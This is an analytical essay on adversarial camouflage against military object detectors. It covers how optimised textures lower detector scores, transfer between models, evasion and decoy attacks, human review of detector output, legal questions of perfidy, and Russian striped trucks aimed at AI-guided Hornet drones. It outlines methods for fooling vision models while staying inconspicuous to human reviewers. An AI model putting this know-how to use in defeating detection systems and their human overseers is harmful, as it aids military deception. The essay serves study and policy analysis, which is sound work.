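# Looking ordinary to human operators as the limit on attacks against military image recognition

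## Detectors, adversarial patterns and the people who check them

Armed forces use image-recognition software to search pictures from drones, aircraft and satellites for vehicles, weapons and people. Alhajjar (2022), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, described its use in Iraq and Syria to pick out people and objects of interest. The software makes mistakes, and an opponent can provoke them by painting a vehicle, draping it, or laying something on the ground beside it. Usually a person also looks at some of the same pictures, so an opponent who wants to fool the software has to consider that person too. Researchers disagree about how much this matters.

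### From photograph to report

Suppose a drone photographs a supply truck at the edge of a wood. The picture goes to a detector, a trained model that marks objects in an image and gives each a label and a confidence score. (A classifier, the simpler kind of model used in much of the early research, gives one label to the whole picture.) The detector returns three rectangles: one around the truck, labeled "truck" with a score of 0.91; one around a farm shed, also labeled "truck", with a score of 0.34; and one around a hedge, with a score of 0.08. These numbers are invented, but real output has this form.

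The score is a number from 0 to 1 that the model learned to produce in training. It is safe to read as a probability only if someone has checked it on similar pictures. For a score of 0.91, that means checking that 91 in 100 rectangles with that score contain a truck.

Whether the software "finds" the truck also depends partly on a person's decision about which rectangles it should report. That person usually sets a confidence threshold, and the software reports every rectangle that scores at or above it and drops the rest. At a threshold of 0.5, the software reports only the truck in the drone's photograph. With the same model and photograph, it reports both the truck and the shed at 0.3 and nothing at 0.95.

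Recall measures what gets through. It is the share of real targets that the detector reports:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{real targets reported}}{\text{real targets reported} + \text{real targets missed}}$$

If a day's pictures contain 40 trucks and the detector reports 34 of them, recall is 85 per cent. Lowering the detection threshold never lowers recall and may raise it, but the detector also mistakes more sheds for trucks, and someone has to spend time checking each one.

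To hide the truck, its owner has to get the detector's score below the threshold. A paint scheme that cuts the score from 0.91 to 0.45 hides the truck from a unit that runs the detector at a threshold of 0.5, but not from one that runs it at 0.3. The owner will rarely know which of these units is overhead.

Published results also hold only for the detector and threshold that the researchers used. They are usually reported as an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the pattern makes the detector err as intended, so they also depend on what counts as a trial. For *VFACamou* (2026), researchers printed textures that hide people from detectors and filmed them outdoors in various poses and from various angles and distances. They scored each video frame separately, counting it as a success if the detector missed the person in it. A drone that circles a truck takes hundreds of frames.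 A pattern that works in nine frames out of ten will not keep the truck out of the report if the software passes on anything it finds in a single frame, but it might if the software waits for a run of consecutive detections.

### How a designer finds a pattern

An adversarial pattern is a physical texture, patch or arrangement designed to make a detector err. The idea grew out of work on image files around 2013, when two research groups independently found that they could compute small changes to an input that made a trained model give the wrong answer. In one group's pictures the changes were too slight to see. Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial examples" for such inputs, prefers a definition that doesn't depend on the size of the change. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), he defines an adversarial example as any input that an attacker has intentionally designed to cause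 a mistake. His example is a phone photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model tagged only as "material". The photograph fits his definition because he had deliberately looked for a strange setting that would fool the model.

Finding an odd apple takes patience. Finding a texture that works on a truck from most directions takes computation. In outline, the designer starts with a three-dimensional computer model of the truck, a texture wrapped around it, and a detector. A program renders the truck from some simulated viewpoint, runs the detector on the result and records the score. A detector is a long chain of arithmetic, so the program can also work out how a slight change of colour at each point of the texture would move that score. It shifts the texture a little in the direction that lowers the score, picks another viewpoint, and repeats. Written as an objective:

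$$\min_{T}\ \mathbb{E}_{v}\big[\,s(R(T,v))\,\big]$$

Here *T* is the texture, *v* is a view (a combination of height, angle, distance and lighting), *R* renders the truck in that texture from that view, and *s* is the detector's score for the truck. 𝔼 is the average over views. Without it, the search tends to find a texture that works from one position but fails when the drone moves.

This objective does not include how a texture looks to people, so the search can produce any texture that lowers the score, however garish. Some designers therefore add a term that penalises departures from a chosen style. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) cites one such method, AdvCAM, which steers the texture towards a reference picture. Simulators also offer a limited range of vehicle models and ready-made scenes, according to the same paper, and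 a texture that works in simulation may not work on a real vehicle in a real field.

The larger difficulty is that *s* in the formula is the score from a particular detector, which the attacker does not normally have. Researchers call an attack "white box" when the attacker has the full model and "black box" when the attacker lacks it, though Goodfellow complains that papers use "black box" for many different degrees of access. An attacker without the real model can train a substitute, design the pattern to fool that, and hope that the pattern transfers, meaning that it also fools the real model.

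Adversarial images sometimes work very well against models they weren't designed to fool. In a 2016 experiment that Goodfellow reproduces, Liu and colleagues altered images to fool four classifiers, then showed them to a fifth that they hadn't used in the design. The fifth classifier got at most 6 per cent of them right. But the attackers controlled every pixel of those image files, and they were attacking classifiers rather than detectors. Results against detectors are more uneven. In the *VFACamou* comparison of eight detectors, the new method's success rate ranges from about 96 per cent against two of them to 40 per cent against YOLOv3, an old and widely used model. Four earlier methods do far worse against some detectors, and two of them succeed only about 0.1 per cent of the time against YOLOv9, a newer model. A designer who guesses wrong about the enemy's software could end up with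 an oddly painted truck that the software still detects.

### Changing the truck or changing the file

An attacker can interfere at two points between the truck and the report. A digital attack changes the image file after the camera takes the picture, so the attacker needs access to the drone's data link, the ground station or the storage. A physical attack changes the truck or its surroundings without touching the opponent's electronics.

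Researchers first conceived of adversarial patches digitally, as changes to raw pixel values, and only later showed that such attacks could carry over to physical objects (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022, *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*). Much of the digital work uses norm-bounded perturbations, which are pixel changes whose total size, by a fixed mathematical measure, stays under a set limit. That limit has no natural counterpart for a truck, because its owner controls the paint, not the pixels, and the same paint gives different pixels at noon and at dusk, or from 200 metres and from 2,000.

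U.S. military rules cover both routes. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) governs American weapons with autonomous functions. Its list of possible causes of weapon system failure includes enemy cyber-attacks and supply-chain infiltration, as well as decoys, spoofing and other enemy countermeasures. The directive also requires testing against adversaries who adapt and use realistic countermeasures, so American testers are supposed to consider threats such as a patterned truck.

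After a digital attack, the operator might see the altered file, or might see the original if the change was made on the branch that feeds the detector. Paint on a truck, however, appears in every visible-light picture of that side, and anyone who walks past can see it.

### Missing trucks, false trucks and wrong labels

Adversarial patterns can be designed to cause different errors. An evasion attack causes a false negative, where the detector misses a real object. For example, a truck is in the photograph, but no rectangle around it scores high enough to reach the threshold. A decoy attack causes a false positive, where the detector reports a target that is not there. It might label a few painted panels in a field "truck" with a score of 0.8, which could lead to a missile strike on the panels.

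In a mislabeling attack, the detector finds the object but gives it the wrong label. Alhajjar's military examples are an enemy fighter jet labeled as a bird, an explosive device labeled as a rock, and friendly combat vehicles labeled as the enemy's. Goodfellow calls an attack untargeted if any wrong label will do, and targeted if the attacker needs a particular one. To fool a face-recognition lock, for example, an intruder needs a targeted attack, because the lock opens only for people with access. If the truck's owner wants a drone to leave it alone, "bus" may work as well as no label, provided that the software filters out buses before anyone sees the list.

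Most of the published work, including the best-known sceptical study, concerns hiding things. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) examined attacks meant to cause false negatives. They judged many of them infeasible in practice, partly because the attacker has to know so much about the model. Their finding does not establish whether decoys face the same obstacles.

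The kind of error also affects whether an operator inspects the image. A successful decoy attack puts a rectangle on the operator's screen, which directs their attention to the spot where the pattern lies. Successful evasion produces no rectangle, so an operator will see the truck only if they are looking at the picture for some other reason. All else equal, people are therefore more likely to catch a decoy.

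### Who checks the report

The reviewer is the operator or imagery analyst who checks what the detector reports. How much reviewers can do about a fooled detector depends on their place in the process that leads from the image to the use of a weapon. The U.S. Department of Defense distinguishes three arrangements, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches them to the more familiar terms human "in", "on" and "out of" the loop.

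In the first, a person approves each engagement. The American term is a semi-autonomous weapon system, one that engages only targets an operator has selected. Before that selection, the software may find possible targets, rank them and draw the operator's attention to them. The detector draws its rectangle around the truck, the operator looks at the picture, and nothing happens until the operator chooses. The operator can select a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a whole class, such as every tank of a given model. This category also includes "fire and forget" missiles, which home in after launch on a target that a person picked beforehand. The truck may then have to go unrecognised first by a person and, some minutes later, by a seeker that nobody is watching.

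In the second arrangement, the weapon selects and engages targets by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. In the truck example, the supervisor matters mainly when the software has reported something. A person who sees that a "truck" is really painted panels can call off the shot. If the software has missed a real truck, there is no engagement to call off, and the supervisor would have to notice the truck unprompted.

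In the third category, the weapon selects and engages targets on its own once somebody has activated it. People still decide where and when to send it, and they may study its recordings afterwards, but nobody examines the truck as the weapon selects and attacks it. The Congressional Research Service points out that American policy does not forbid such weapons. The policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase that the government deliberately keeps flexible and that does not mean manual control. The wording of all three categories may change because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days.

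The same drone can operate under more than one of these arrangements. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article in Just Security, gives the example of the Altius, made by the American company Anduril. The Altius can carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator "on the loop", but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to engage or abort. Russia's V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence has described as autonomous, can reportedly find, choose and attack a target without an operator. Someone who paints a truck to fool a drone may not know which kind of drone will come, or what orders its crew has.

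Much detection also happens outside these categories. The directive covers weapons but not unarmed platforms, so if the drone over the wood carries only a camera, none of the three labels applies to it. Its pictures go to an analyst, perhaps hours later and far away, who may be mapping supply routes rather than aiming a weapon.

Alhajjar recommends keeping people in or on the loop partly because people working with AI can recognise an adversarial attack and steer the system back. This is plausible for a truck painted in swirling purple and orange, but less obviously so for one with slightly odd brown blotches, which might pass for a hurried paint job in the field. It doesn't help where nobody looks. The truck's owner must lower a detector's score and may also need to make the truck look ordinary to a person, who could be an operator with a few seconds and a small picture, an analyst with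 an afternoon and the full-size file, or a soldier on the road. How the truck must look therefore depends on who, if anyone, will see it.

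## Invisible changes or ordinary appearance: two views of what an attacker needs

Much of the research on fooling image recognition assumes an observer who can compare the altered picture with the original. A change is imperceptible if even this observer cannot see it. On the rival view, most attackers need only an inconspicuous change, one that is visible but gives the observer no reason for suspicion. For example, a camouflage net added to a truck since last week is inconspicuous, although anyone with last week's photograph can see the change.

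### The standard problem

Most work on imperceptible changes starts from a single optimisation problem. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, found the same rules in well over fifty papers, most of them about defences. In their notation, the attacker looks for

$$\delta_{adv} = \underset{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon}{\arg\max}\; L(x+\delta,\, y)$$

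Here *x* is the original picture, stored as a list of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue, and *y* is the correct label, say "truck". The attacker's change, δ, is a list of the same length that gives the amount to add to each number in *x*, so *x* + δ is the altered picture. The loss, *L*, measures how wrong the model's answer is. It is near zero when the model confidently answers "truck" and large when it confidently answers something else. "Arg max" means the δ that makes the loss as large as possible.

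The condition underneath makes this a norm-bounded perturbation. ‖δ‖ₚ is the size of the change, ε is the largest size allowed, and *p* sets how to measure size. With *p* = ∞, the size is the biggest change to any single number in the list. With *p* = 2, it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is ordinary straight-line distance. With *p* = 0, it is how many numbers changed. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give 8/255 as a typical limit. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, so under that limit a pixel with a value of 120 can end up between 112 and 128.

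Researchers then run the search on a set of test pictures and report how often the model still gets the right answer. Unlike the search for a truck texture, this one doesn't involve paint or viewpoint.

### The case for a strict limit

The problem would be pointless without some limit on the attacker's changes. An attacker who could change every pixel could replace the truck with an empty field, and a detector that then reported no truck would be correct. Rando and colleagues similarly note that replacing a cat with a dog is not an interesting attack, so researchers adopted the norm as a stand-in for visual similarity. If ε is small enough, everyone can agree that *y* is still the right label without checking each altered picture.

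The limit also makes results comparable, because once a laboratory states its *p* and ε, others can try to break its defence on the same terms. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that a claim of robustness without such terms is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. The field had good reason to want strict terms, since by Gilmer and colleagues' count, three papers had shown that 18 earlier defences were weaker than their inventors reported. *RobustBench* (2020), a public benchmark that ranks defences, also uses norm limits to make results comparable.

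Searching for the worst case also finds failures that ordinary testing misses. Carlini and colleagues compare a system that never fails with one that fails once in a billion tries. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of telling them apart, but an attacker who searches deliberately may find the failure quickly.

The most ambitious argument for norm-bounded tests is that they set a minimum standard. Carlini and colleagues accept that the rules are "highly limited" and that passing the test does not make a model safe against realistic attacks, but they think a model that fails it will almost certainly fail against those attacks too. Rando and colleagues and the *RobustBench* paper both use the common phrase that robustness to small changes is "necessary but not sufficient". Models still fail these tests. Rando and colleagues call the problem "largely unsolved",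 and *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) reports that progress on the benchmark has levelled off. A buyer of military software could reasonably doubt that a detector that cannot withstand a change of eight brightness steps would withstand a determined attacker using paint.

This argument is stronger for image files than for trucks. A test sets a strict minimum only if the real attacker can do everything the imagined attacker can. The truck's owner cannot edit the pixels directly, but Carlini and colleagues themselves point out that researchers often assume, without saying so, that the attacker does. A detector might therefore fail the pixel test and still detect a truck however it is painted. "Almost certainly" is a reasonable judgement from experience, but it isn't a proof.

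Passing a test with a norm limit is also weak evidence that a defence is secure. Gilmer and colleagues took the leading defence for a standard set of handwritten digits, which nobody had yet broken within the norm limit, and attacked it without that limit. When they changed only the background around each digit, the defence failed every time. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also worked, with a median of six tries, and a person could still read the digits.

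An attacker also has reason to prefer invisible changes because they help keep the attack secret. Gilmer and colleagues, who criticize the standard rules, accept that a less noticeable attack may be easier to deny and may work for longer before anyone discovers it. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (2024), the legal scholar Jonathan Kwik goes further and describes completely indistinguishable changes as the most powerful kind. He cites an early experiment in which an average distortion of about 0.0065 made a model misclassify its images completely. People could not see the change even with both versions side by side, a comparison Kwik calls "a luxury no commander will have on the battlefield".

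Kwik offers that remark as evidence of how well attackers can hide a change, but it also weakens the case for hiding changes so well. If the commander cannot compare the picture with the original, the attacker gains little by making the two look identical.

### What pixel distance misses

‖δ‖ₚ does not measure visibility very well, which is a problem even for researchers who want invisible changes. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of a picture shifted sideways by one pixel. Suppose a dark truck, with a pixel value of 50, stands against pale ground with a value of 200. After the shift, a column of pixels along one side of the truck changes from 200 to 50, and one along the other side changes from 50 to 200. With *p* = ∞, the size of the change is 150, almost 19 times the usual limit of 8, so the standard rules forbid it even though hardly anyone would notice it.

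The limit can also allow changes that are obvious to people. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that this can happen with noise on a smooth surface such as clear sky. With *p* = 2, two changes of the same size can look very different. In a grey picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, brightening every pixel by 2 steps gives a distance of √(1,000,000 × 2²) = 2,000, and nobody will see it. Brightening a single block of 10 by 10 pixels by 200 steps gives √(100 × 200²), which is also 2,000, but it puts a white square on the truck's door.

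The norm treats all pixels alike, but people care more about some, such as those that form edges. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of removing a few important edges, a small change by the norm that looks large to a person. According to *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), researchers keep using pixel norms partly because computers calculate them quickly, and an attack may need to measure the distance many times.

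*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) uses a better measure than the pixel norm. It passes the original and altered pictures through a neural network and compares the network's internal responses, which track people's judgements of similarity fairly well. The match may be worse for the small changes that matter here. A behavioural study, *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), found that neither pixel norms nor several alternatives fitted what people saw. A recent textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), also describes the norm as "not a complete theory of perceptual similarity".

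Even a perfect measure would give the distance between two pictures, but a reviewer who checks a drone's images usually has only one of them.

### What the attacker is free to change

Gilmer and colleagues start with an attacker's goal and work out how much freedom it leaves the attacker in choosing inputs. They describe five classes of attacker, which differ in the inputs they may give the model.

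| Class | What the attacker may use | Example from Gilmer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable | A given input, with changes that no person can detect | None that they found compelling |
| Content-preserving | A given input, with any changes that keep its content | A pirated broadcast of a boxing match, cropped or refilmed to get past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious | Any input that looks real to a person | A disguise that gets a banned person past cameras and guards |
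| Content-constrained | Any input with the required content or function | Spam that still advertises the product, or malware that still runs |
| Unconstrained | Anything at all | Whatever unlocks a stolen phone when held up to its camera |

The classes differ partly in whether the attacker must start from an original. The pirate has to use that night's boxing match, whereas the spammer can make a new picture, which has no original to measure changes against.

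Their example of a guarded entrance shows why this matters when people are watching. Cameras compare everyone who enters an area with a database of the faces of a banned group. Guards at the entrance have not memorised those faces, but they check that visitors' faces are visible and watch for suspicious behaviour. Any member of the group can go in wearing a disguise, as long as they look like a real person with a mostly uncovered face. The disguise can change their appearance enormously, because the guards never saw the face underneath and have nothing to compare it with. Without guards, the disguise would only have to fool the cameras.

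A reviewer looking at a truck is often in the guards' position. So are the police in another of Gilmer and colleagues' examples, a driver who wants to defeat a traffic camera. Officers may stop the car for some other reason, and people may review the camera's pictures. The driver would therefore prefer something that also works on people and looks innocent, and "simulated mud" is one of their suggestions. (They think that attackers would often do better with such simple methods than with adversarial patterns at all.)

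Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product, service or system that someone would want to attack and where the change had to be indistinguishable. They reported finding no compelling example. Attackers would often benefit from being less noticeable, but one who could not make an invisible change could still use a visible one or start from a different input. The same reasoning applies to secrecy. It can provide deniability and keep an attack working for longer, but an attacker may give up some of each for a pattern that works more reliably.

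The failed search is limited evidence about military attacks. The paper describes its examples as sketches and a first, cursory step, and nearly all of them are civilian. It did not survey armies, and its search ended in 2018. It does show that researchers who justify invisible changes on security grounds should give an example, and that the usual ones, such as doctored stop signs and forged cheques, don't work well.

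The two sides of the disagreement overlap. Goodfellow, whose broad definition of an adversarial example puts no limit on the size of the change, is an author of both the 2018 critique and the 2019 defence. According to the critique, he and two colleagues intended the norm-bounded problem as a toy problem that was easy to score, and hoped its solution would carry over to harder problems. So far it has not carried over well. In a footnote to the critique, Goodfellow adds that research on small changes can still be useful basic science about how these models work.

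### The five classes and the truck

To make an indistinguishable change, the truck's owner would need new paint that photographs exactly like the old. An exact match could matter only to a reviewer with an earlier picture of the same truck, such as an analyst who has watched one depot for a month. Even that analyst expects trucks to get dirty, lose panels and gain nets, so the change only has to look like normal use. Tiny changes make more sense in a compromised image feed, where someone may have a clean copy of the file to compare.

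A content-preserving change would leave this particular truck recognisable, however odd it looked. Most of the people who need to recognise it are on the owner's side, including drivers who have to find it and gunners who might otherwise shoot at it. The owner also faces a content constraint whoever is watching, because the truck still has to carry its load and the driver still has to see out. One truck can therefore fall under several of the classes that Gilmer and colleagues present as alternatives.

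If no person sees the pictures in time to act on them, the enemy imposes no limit on a truck's appearance, and purple and orange swirls are as good as any other pattern. If a reviewer may look, the truck's owner needs something non-suspicious. The published definition of that term is a little loose for military use, because it requires only an input that a person would accept as real, and a purple and orange truck meets that requirement. The owner needs the reviewer to see nothing worth asking about, so "inconspicuous" is the better word.

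### Two meanings of "ordinary"

A truck can look ordinary in two ways. It can look normal for a military vehicle, with camouflage paint, unit markings, mud, netting and perhaps a mismatched door. Or it can pass as civilian, like a baker's van or a farm lorry. People who write about inconspicuous patterns can easily confuse the two, although they affect a reviewer very differently.

A reviewer who looks directly at a truck with a camouflage-like pattern may not realize that the pattern was designed to fool software, but can still recognize an army truck and report it or order a strike on it. The pattern therefore helps mainly when the reviewer only glances at the picture, sees it too late to act, or has no reason to look at that part of it. In each case, the owner hopes nobody will wonder why the detector missed the truck. A truck that passes as a baker's van can withstand much longer inspection,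 because the reviewer sees it clearly and decides to leave it alone.

Decoy attacks raise a different difficulty, because the detector's report prompts a reviewer to look. If the detector reports painted panels as a truck but the reviewer sees scrap, the reviewer dismisses the report. The decoy fails because the panels look ordinary, and they would have to look like a truck to deceive the reviewer as well.

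### Camouflage, civilian disguise and the law

The law of armed conflict also treats military camouflage and civilian disguise differently. The main text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 37 permits ruses of war, which are acts meant to mislead an enemy, and gives camouflage and decoys as examples. The glossary of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists paints, nets and smoke. As Price (2020) observes, a deception is lawful unless it is perfidious, meaning that it exploits the enemy's trust in legal protection, or breaks another specific rule. A truck in adversarial camouflage easily meets this test. Kwik likewise treats countermeasures against AI as generally lawful ruses and compares becoming invisible to the software to wearing camouflage.

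The same article forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Perfidy means inviting the enemy to believe that the law protects someone, with the intention of betraying that belief. Examples include pretending to surrender or to be a civilian. Suppose an army paints an ammunition truck to look like a baker's van. If soldiers use the disguise to reach a checkpoint and then open fire on the guards, they risk breaking this rule. If the van drives past a drone and delivers its ammunition, nobody has been killed, injured or captured through the deception. Kwik calls a betrayal that brings only a military advantage "simple perfidy". He still objects to it, because soldiers who encounter it learn to distrust real baker's vans.

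According to CCDCOE's *Perfidy and ruses of war*, a guide to the law on cyber operations from a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia, the ban on perfidy does not cover an operation that damages only property, and lawyers disagree over whether it covers capture. Israel and the United States have not joined the Protocol and dispute how much harm the rule requires. Lawyers also disagree over whether making a military object look civilian is perfidious in itself. Those who think it is not point out that ambushes, cover, booby-traps and landmines can all involve such disguises and are not banned as perfidy, but they make an exception for objects with special protection.

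In January 2026 the New York Times reported that U.S. forces had used an aircraft painted to look civilian in a strike on a boat in the Caribbean on September 2, 2025, which killed 11 people. Officials told the newspaper that the aircraft had no visible military markings and carried its weapons inside the fuselage, according to Human Rights Watch's *New Questions on September US Boat Strike* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that officials also said the aircraft belonged to a fleet of Air Force planes in civilian colours and that nobody had painted it specially for the strike. *Perfidious planes?* (2026), a commentary on a Duke University site, rejects the accusation of perfidy and argues that the newspaper's own earlier sources contradict it. Whether the strike was perfidious depends not only on the paint but also on what the attackers intended and whether the disguise helped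 them to kill.

The rules on emblems are simpler and stricter. Article 38 prohibits improper use of the red cross, the red crescent and similar protective signs, and any unauthorised use of the United Nations emblem. A violation does not require that anyone be hurt, so a red cross on the ammunition truck is unlawful even if the truck only drives past a drone. Article 39 bans the use of neutral countries' flags, insignia and uniforms in an armed conflict. It also bans using the enemy's during attacks or to shield military operations, so the owner may not copy the enemy's unit markings to get past the enemy's drones. Article 39 does not change the separate rules on espionage and on flags at sea.

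Adversarial patterns create a case the drafters did not have in mind. A truck might look like a normal army truck to every person who sees it, while the detector labels it "ambulance" and a weapon does not fire. In his 2024 article, Kwik prefers the view that only a human can be the victim of perfidy, since a machine merely follows its programming. He thinks the case for perfidy is stronger if an operator believes the false label and calls off a strike.

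Two years later, Kwik, Samuel White and Dora Velenczei proposed a broader reading in *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), published by the Lieber Institute at West Point. They imagine a convoy that enemy software classifies as medical. The software advises against an attack, and the convoy then releases armed drones that kill the defenders. They consider such deception perfidy if someone deliberately causes the enemy's system to treat something as protected and then exploits the resulting restraint to harm people. They worry that otherwise, the more carefully an army built its software to spare ambulances, the easier the army would be to attack, which would give it a reason to build the software less carefully. This is a good argument about what the law should cover, but it is harder to say whether Article 37 already covers such deception, since it refers to an adversary's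 confidence and belief.

Intent is also hard to prove when the truck's owner cannot see the enemy's screen. In the Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), Kwik points out that the side using a pattern may know only that it works, and not that the enemy's software has labeled its soldiers as Red Cross staff. He thinks intent to abuse the law is easier to establish if the designers wanted a protected label than if they would have accepted any wrong one. The designers' code could be useful evidence, because a search that raises the score for "ambulance" is aimed at a protected status, while one that only lowers the score for "truck" is not.

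## The view that appearance does not matter when no person is watching

If a drone finds and strikes its own targets while nobody watches its video, a truck's owner can use any paint that fools the software, however garish. Russian forces seem to have followed similar reasoning in 2026, when they covered some of their supply trucks in white stripes and swirls.

### The argument for ignoring people

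The simplest argument is mathematical. Let *f*(*T*) be the average score that the designer's search tries to lower, for a truck in texture *T*. Then

$$\min_{T \,\in\, \text{all textures}} f(T) \;\le\; \min_{T \,\in\, \text{ordinary-looking textures}} f(T)$$

because every ordinary-looking texture also belongs to the larger set. If the designer searches only among textures that people would accept, the best score may stay the same or get worse, but it can't improve. So a designer with no people to worry about should drop the restriction. (Strictly, this holds only for the detector used in the search. Against the enemy's different detector, an ordinary-looking pattern might happen to do better.)

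Jamming can also remove the human viewer, because it cuts the radio link between a drone and its operator. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at Georgetown University, says in Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) that better jamming pushed developers towards drones that can work without the link. A truck's owner could then use a jammer to cut off the operator and paint to confuse the software that takes over. Some Russian vehicles carry jammers, according to George Barros of the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026). But the owner can't count on the jammer. A Russian blogger cited in the same article says that one Ukrainian drone's control signal hides among civilian Wi-Fi traffic, which Russian jammers leave alone.

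### Stripes and swirls

Photographs of the painted trucks began to circulate in late May 2026. *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026), an article on the defence news site TWZ, reports Ural and KAMAZ heavy trucks in two designs, one with broadly straight, zebra-like stripes and the other with swirling, leaf-like shapes. Both designs cover most of the outside of the truck, including the wheels and tyres. Newdick could not tell whether the white paint was over black or directly on the usual dark green.

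Dazzle paint uses high-contrast shapes that disrupt recognition but make the object easier for a person to notice. The British artist Norman Wilkinson invented it in 1917 to protect ships from German submarines. As Kahn explains, a submarine's crew estimated a ship's speed and heading from cues such as the height of its masts and the angle of its bow, and the painted shapes made those cues harder to read.

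The comparison between ships and trucks is loose. A crew firing a torpedo had to aim at where the ship would be, so they could recognise the ship and still miss. A drone that steers until impact doesn't need to predict so far ahead. Stripes would protect a truck only if they stopped the drone from recognising it or made the drone lose track of it.

The evidence about intent comes from Russian bloggers and websites, not from orders or official statements. One blogger captioned a picture of a striped KAMAZ as an attempt to confuse enemy drones' guidance systems, and another identified the drone as the American-made Hornet. www1.ru's *"Zebra" vs. Hornet UAV* (2026) also describes the scheme as a measure against the Hornet's optical systems. The general purpose is hard to doubt, since white tyres would not help hide a truck from people.

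It is less clear how anyone chose the shapes. None of these accounts mentions a computer search against a detector, and Branka Marijan, a Canadian researcher, calls the paint a relatively quick and cheap measure. Russian volunteers got hold of a downed Hornet and wrote a 100-page report on its components, according to Modern Ghana. There are no reports that they also recovered a working detector, which would let Russia test patterns against the real software.

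### The drone on the other side

The Hornet is a polystyrene drone made by Perennial Autonomy, an American company founded by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. It has a two-metre wingspan, two cameras and a 4.5-kilogram payload, and reportedly costs $6,000. Ukrainian units have published many videos in which the software puts a red square on a truck and the drone dives into the truck.

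The basic model has a range of about 50 kilometres. In *Inside Ukraine's AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines* (Altman, 2026), an officer of the First Corps Azov, a Ukrainian National Guard formation, said his corps had modified its drones to reach up to 250 kilometres and began using them in combat in January or February. The striped trucks appeared about four months later.

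By September Ukraine was using the drones on a large scale. A defence source confirmed to the military publisher Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, or about 110 a day (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). The source also said that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting. With so many Hornets in the air, even paint that only occasionally fooled the software could save some trucks.

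### Outside the training data

The usual explanation of how the paint might work is that it makes trucks look unlike the pictures a detector learned from. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, told the broadcaster RFE/RL that developers feed the algorithm a very large number of labelled pictures. From these it learns to associate colours, patterns, textures and gradients with labels. If nearly all the Russian trucks in those pictures are dark green, and many have the "Z" mark of the invasion, then green paint and a "Z" may help to raise the score. White stripes break up the green and add strong edges that the training pictures lacked. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin describes this as pushing trucks "out of distribution".

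De Cubber also gives a reason Ukraine can't simply make the detector more tolerant of odd paint. Hornets look for targets on roads that civilians also use, and a detector trained on military buses should not label school buses as military. Limiting the detector to a narrow range of appearances makes it safer for civilians but easier to fool with paint, which may be the best technical argument for the stripes.

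None of this shows how far the score falls. A striped KAMAZ still has a KAMAZ's cab, wheels and outline, and the paint might barely affect a detector that relies mainly on shape. De Cubber is confident that unfamiliar patterns would affect performance but does not estimate by how much. One of the Russian bloggers who reported the paint thought it was unlikely to affect modern algorithms. Humphreys thinks it may work better than many people realise, but expects any one design to work only until Ukraine retrains the detector.

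The stripes' effect also depends on the sensor. Marijan points out that they offer very little protection if the drone searches mainly in infrared, because a thermal camera records heat from the truck's engine and body. Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British research institute, says the result also depends on how the drone combines its cameras and whether the paint itself reduces the truck's heat signature. Janes describes the Hornet's tracking system as "optical", which doesn't make clear whether it has a thermal camera.

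### How much control operators keep

Accounts of the Hornet's autonomy seem to conflict, partly because some describe what the drone can do and others describe what its operators allow. The Azov officer said the software can recognise a type of target and attack it without an operator. He told Altman that his corps nevertheless leaves the decision exclusively to a person, but he also said that a person "usually" decides. A spokesperson for Brave1, a Ukrainian defence innovation body, told RFE/RL that drone strikes are "always authorized by a human".

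Barros says the Hornet can pick out a Russian truck even without a connection to its pilot, but that the AI's precise role remains unclear. Perennial Autonomy would not comment on it, and the Ukrainian army did not answer Modern Ghana's questions.

The Janes figures don't show how many strikes had no person involved. "AI guidance and targeting" could mean that the drone chose the truck itself, or that it dived by itself at a truck an operator had chosen. RFE/RL describes the second as a reported "choose-and-forget" process, in which the operator selects an object that the software may have flagged and the drone completes the attack. Operators can also adjust the software's suggestion, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia paints military trucks with zebra stripes to confuse Ukrainian drone AI*.

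Rozouvan also repeats a claim from a Russian security source, quoted by the state news agency Tass, that most Ukrainian drones fly autonomously while some remain under active control. But the source was talking about drones on pre-programmed routes, and a drone can follow such a route without choosing its own target.

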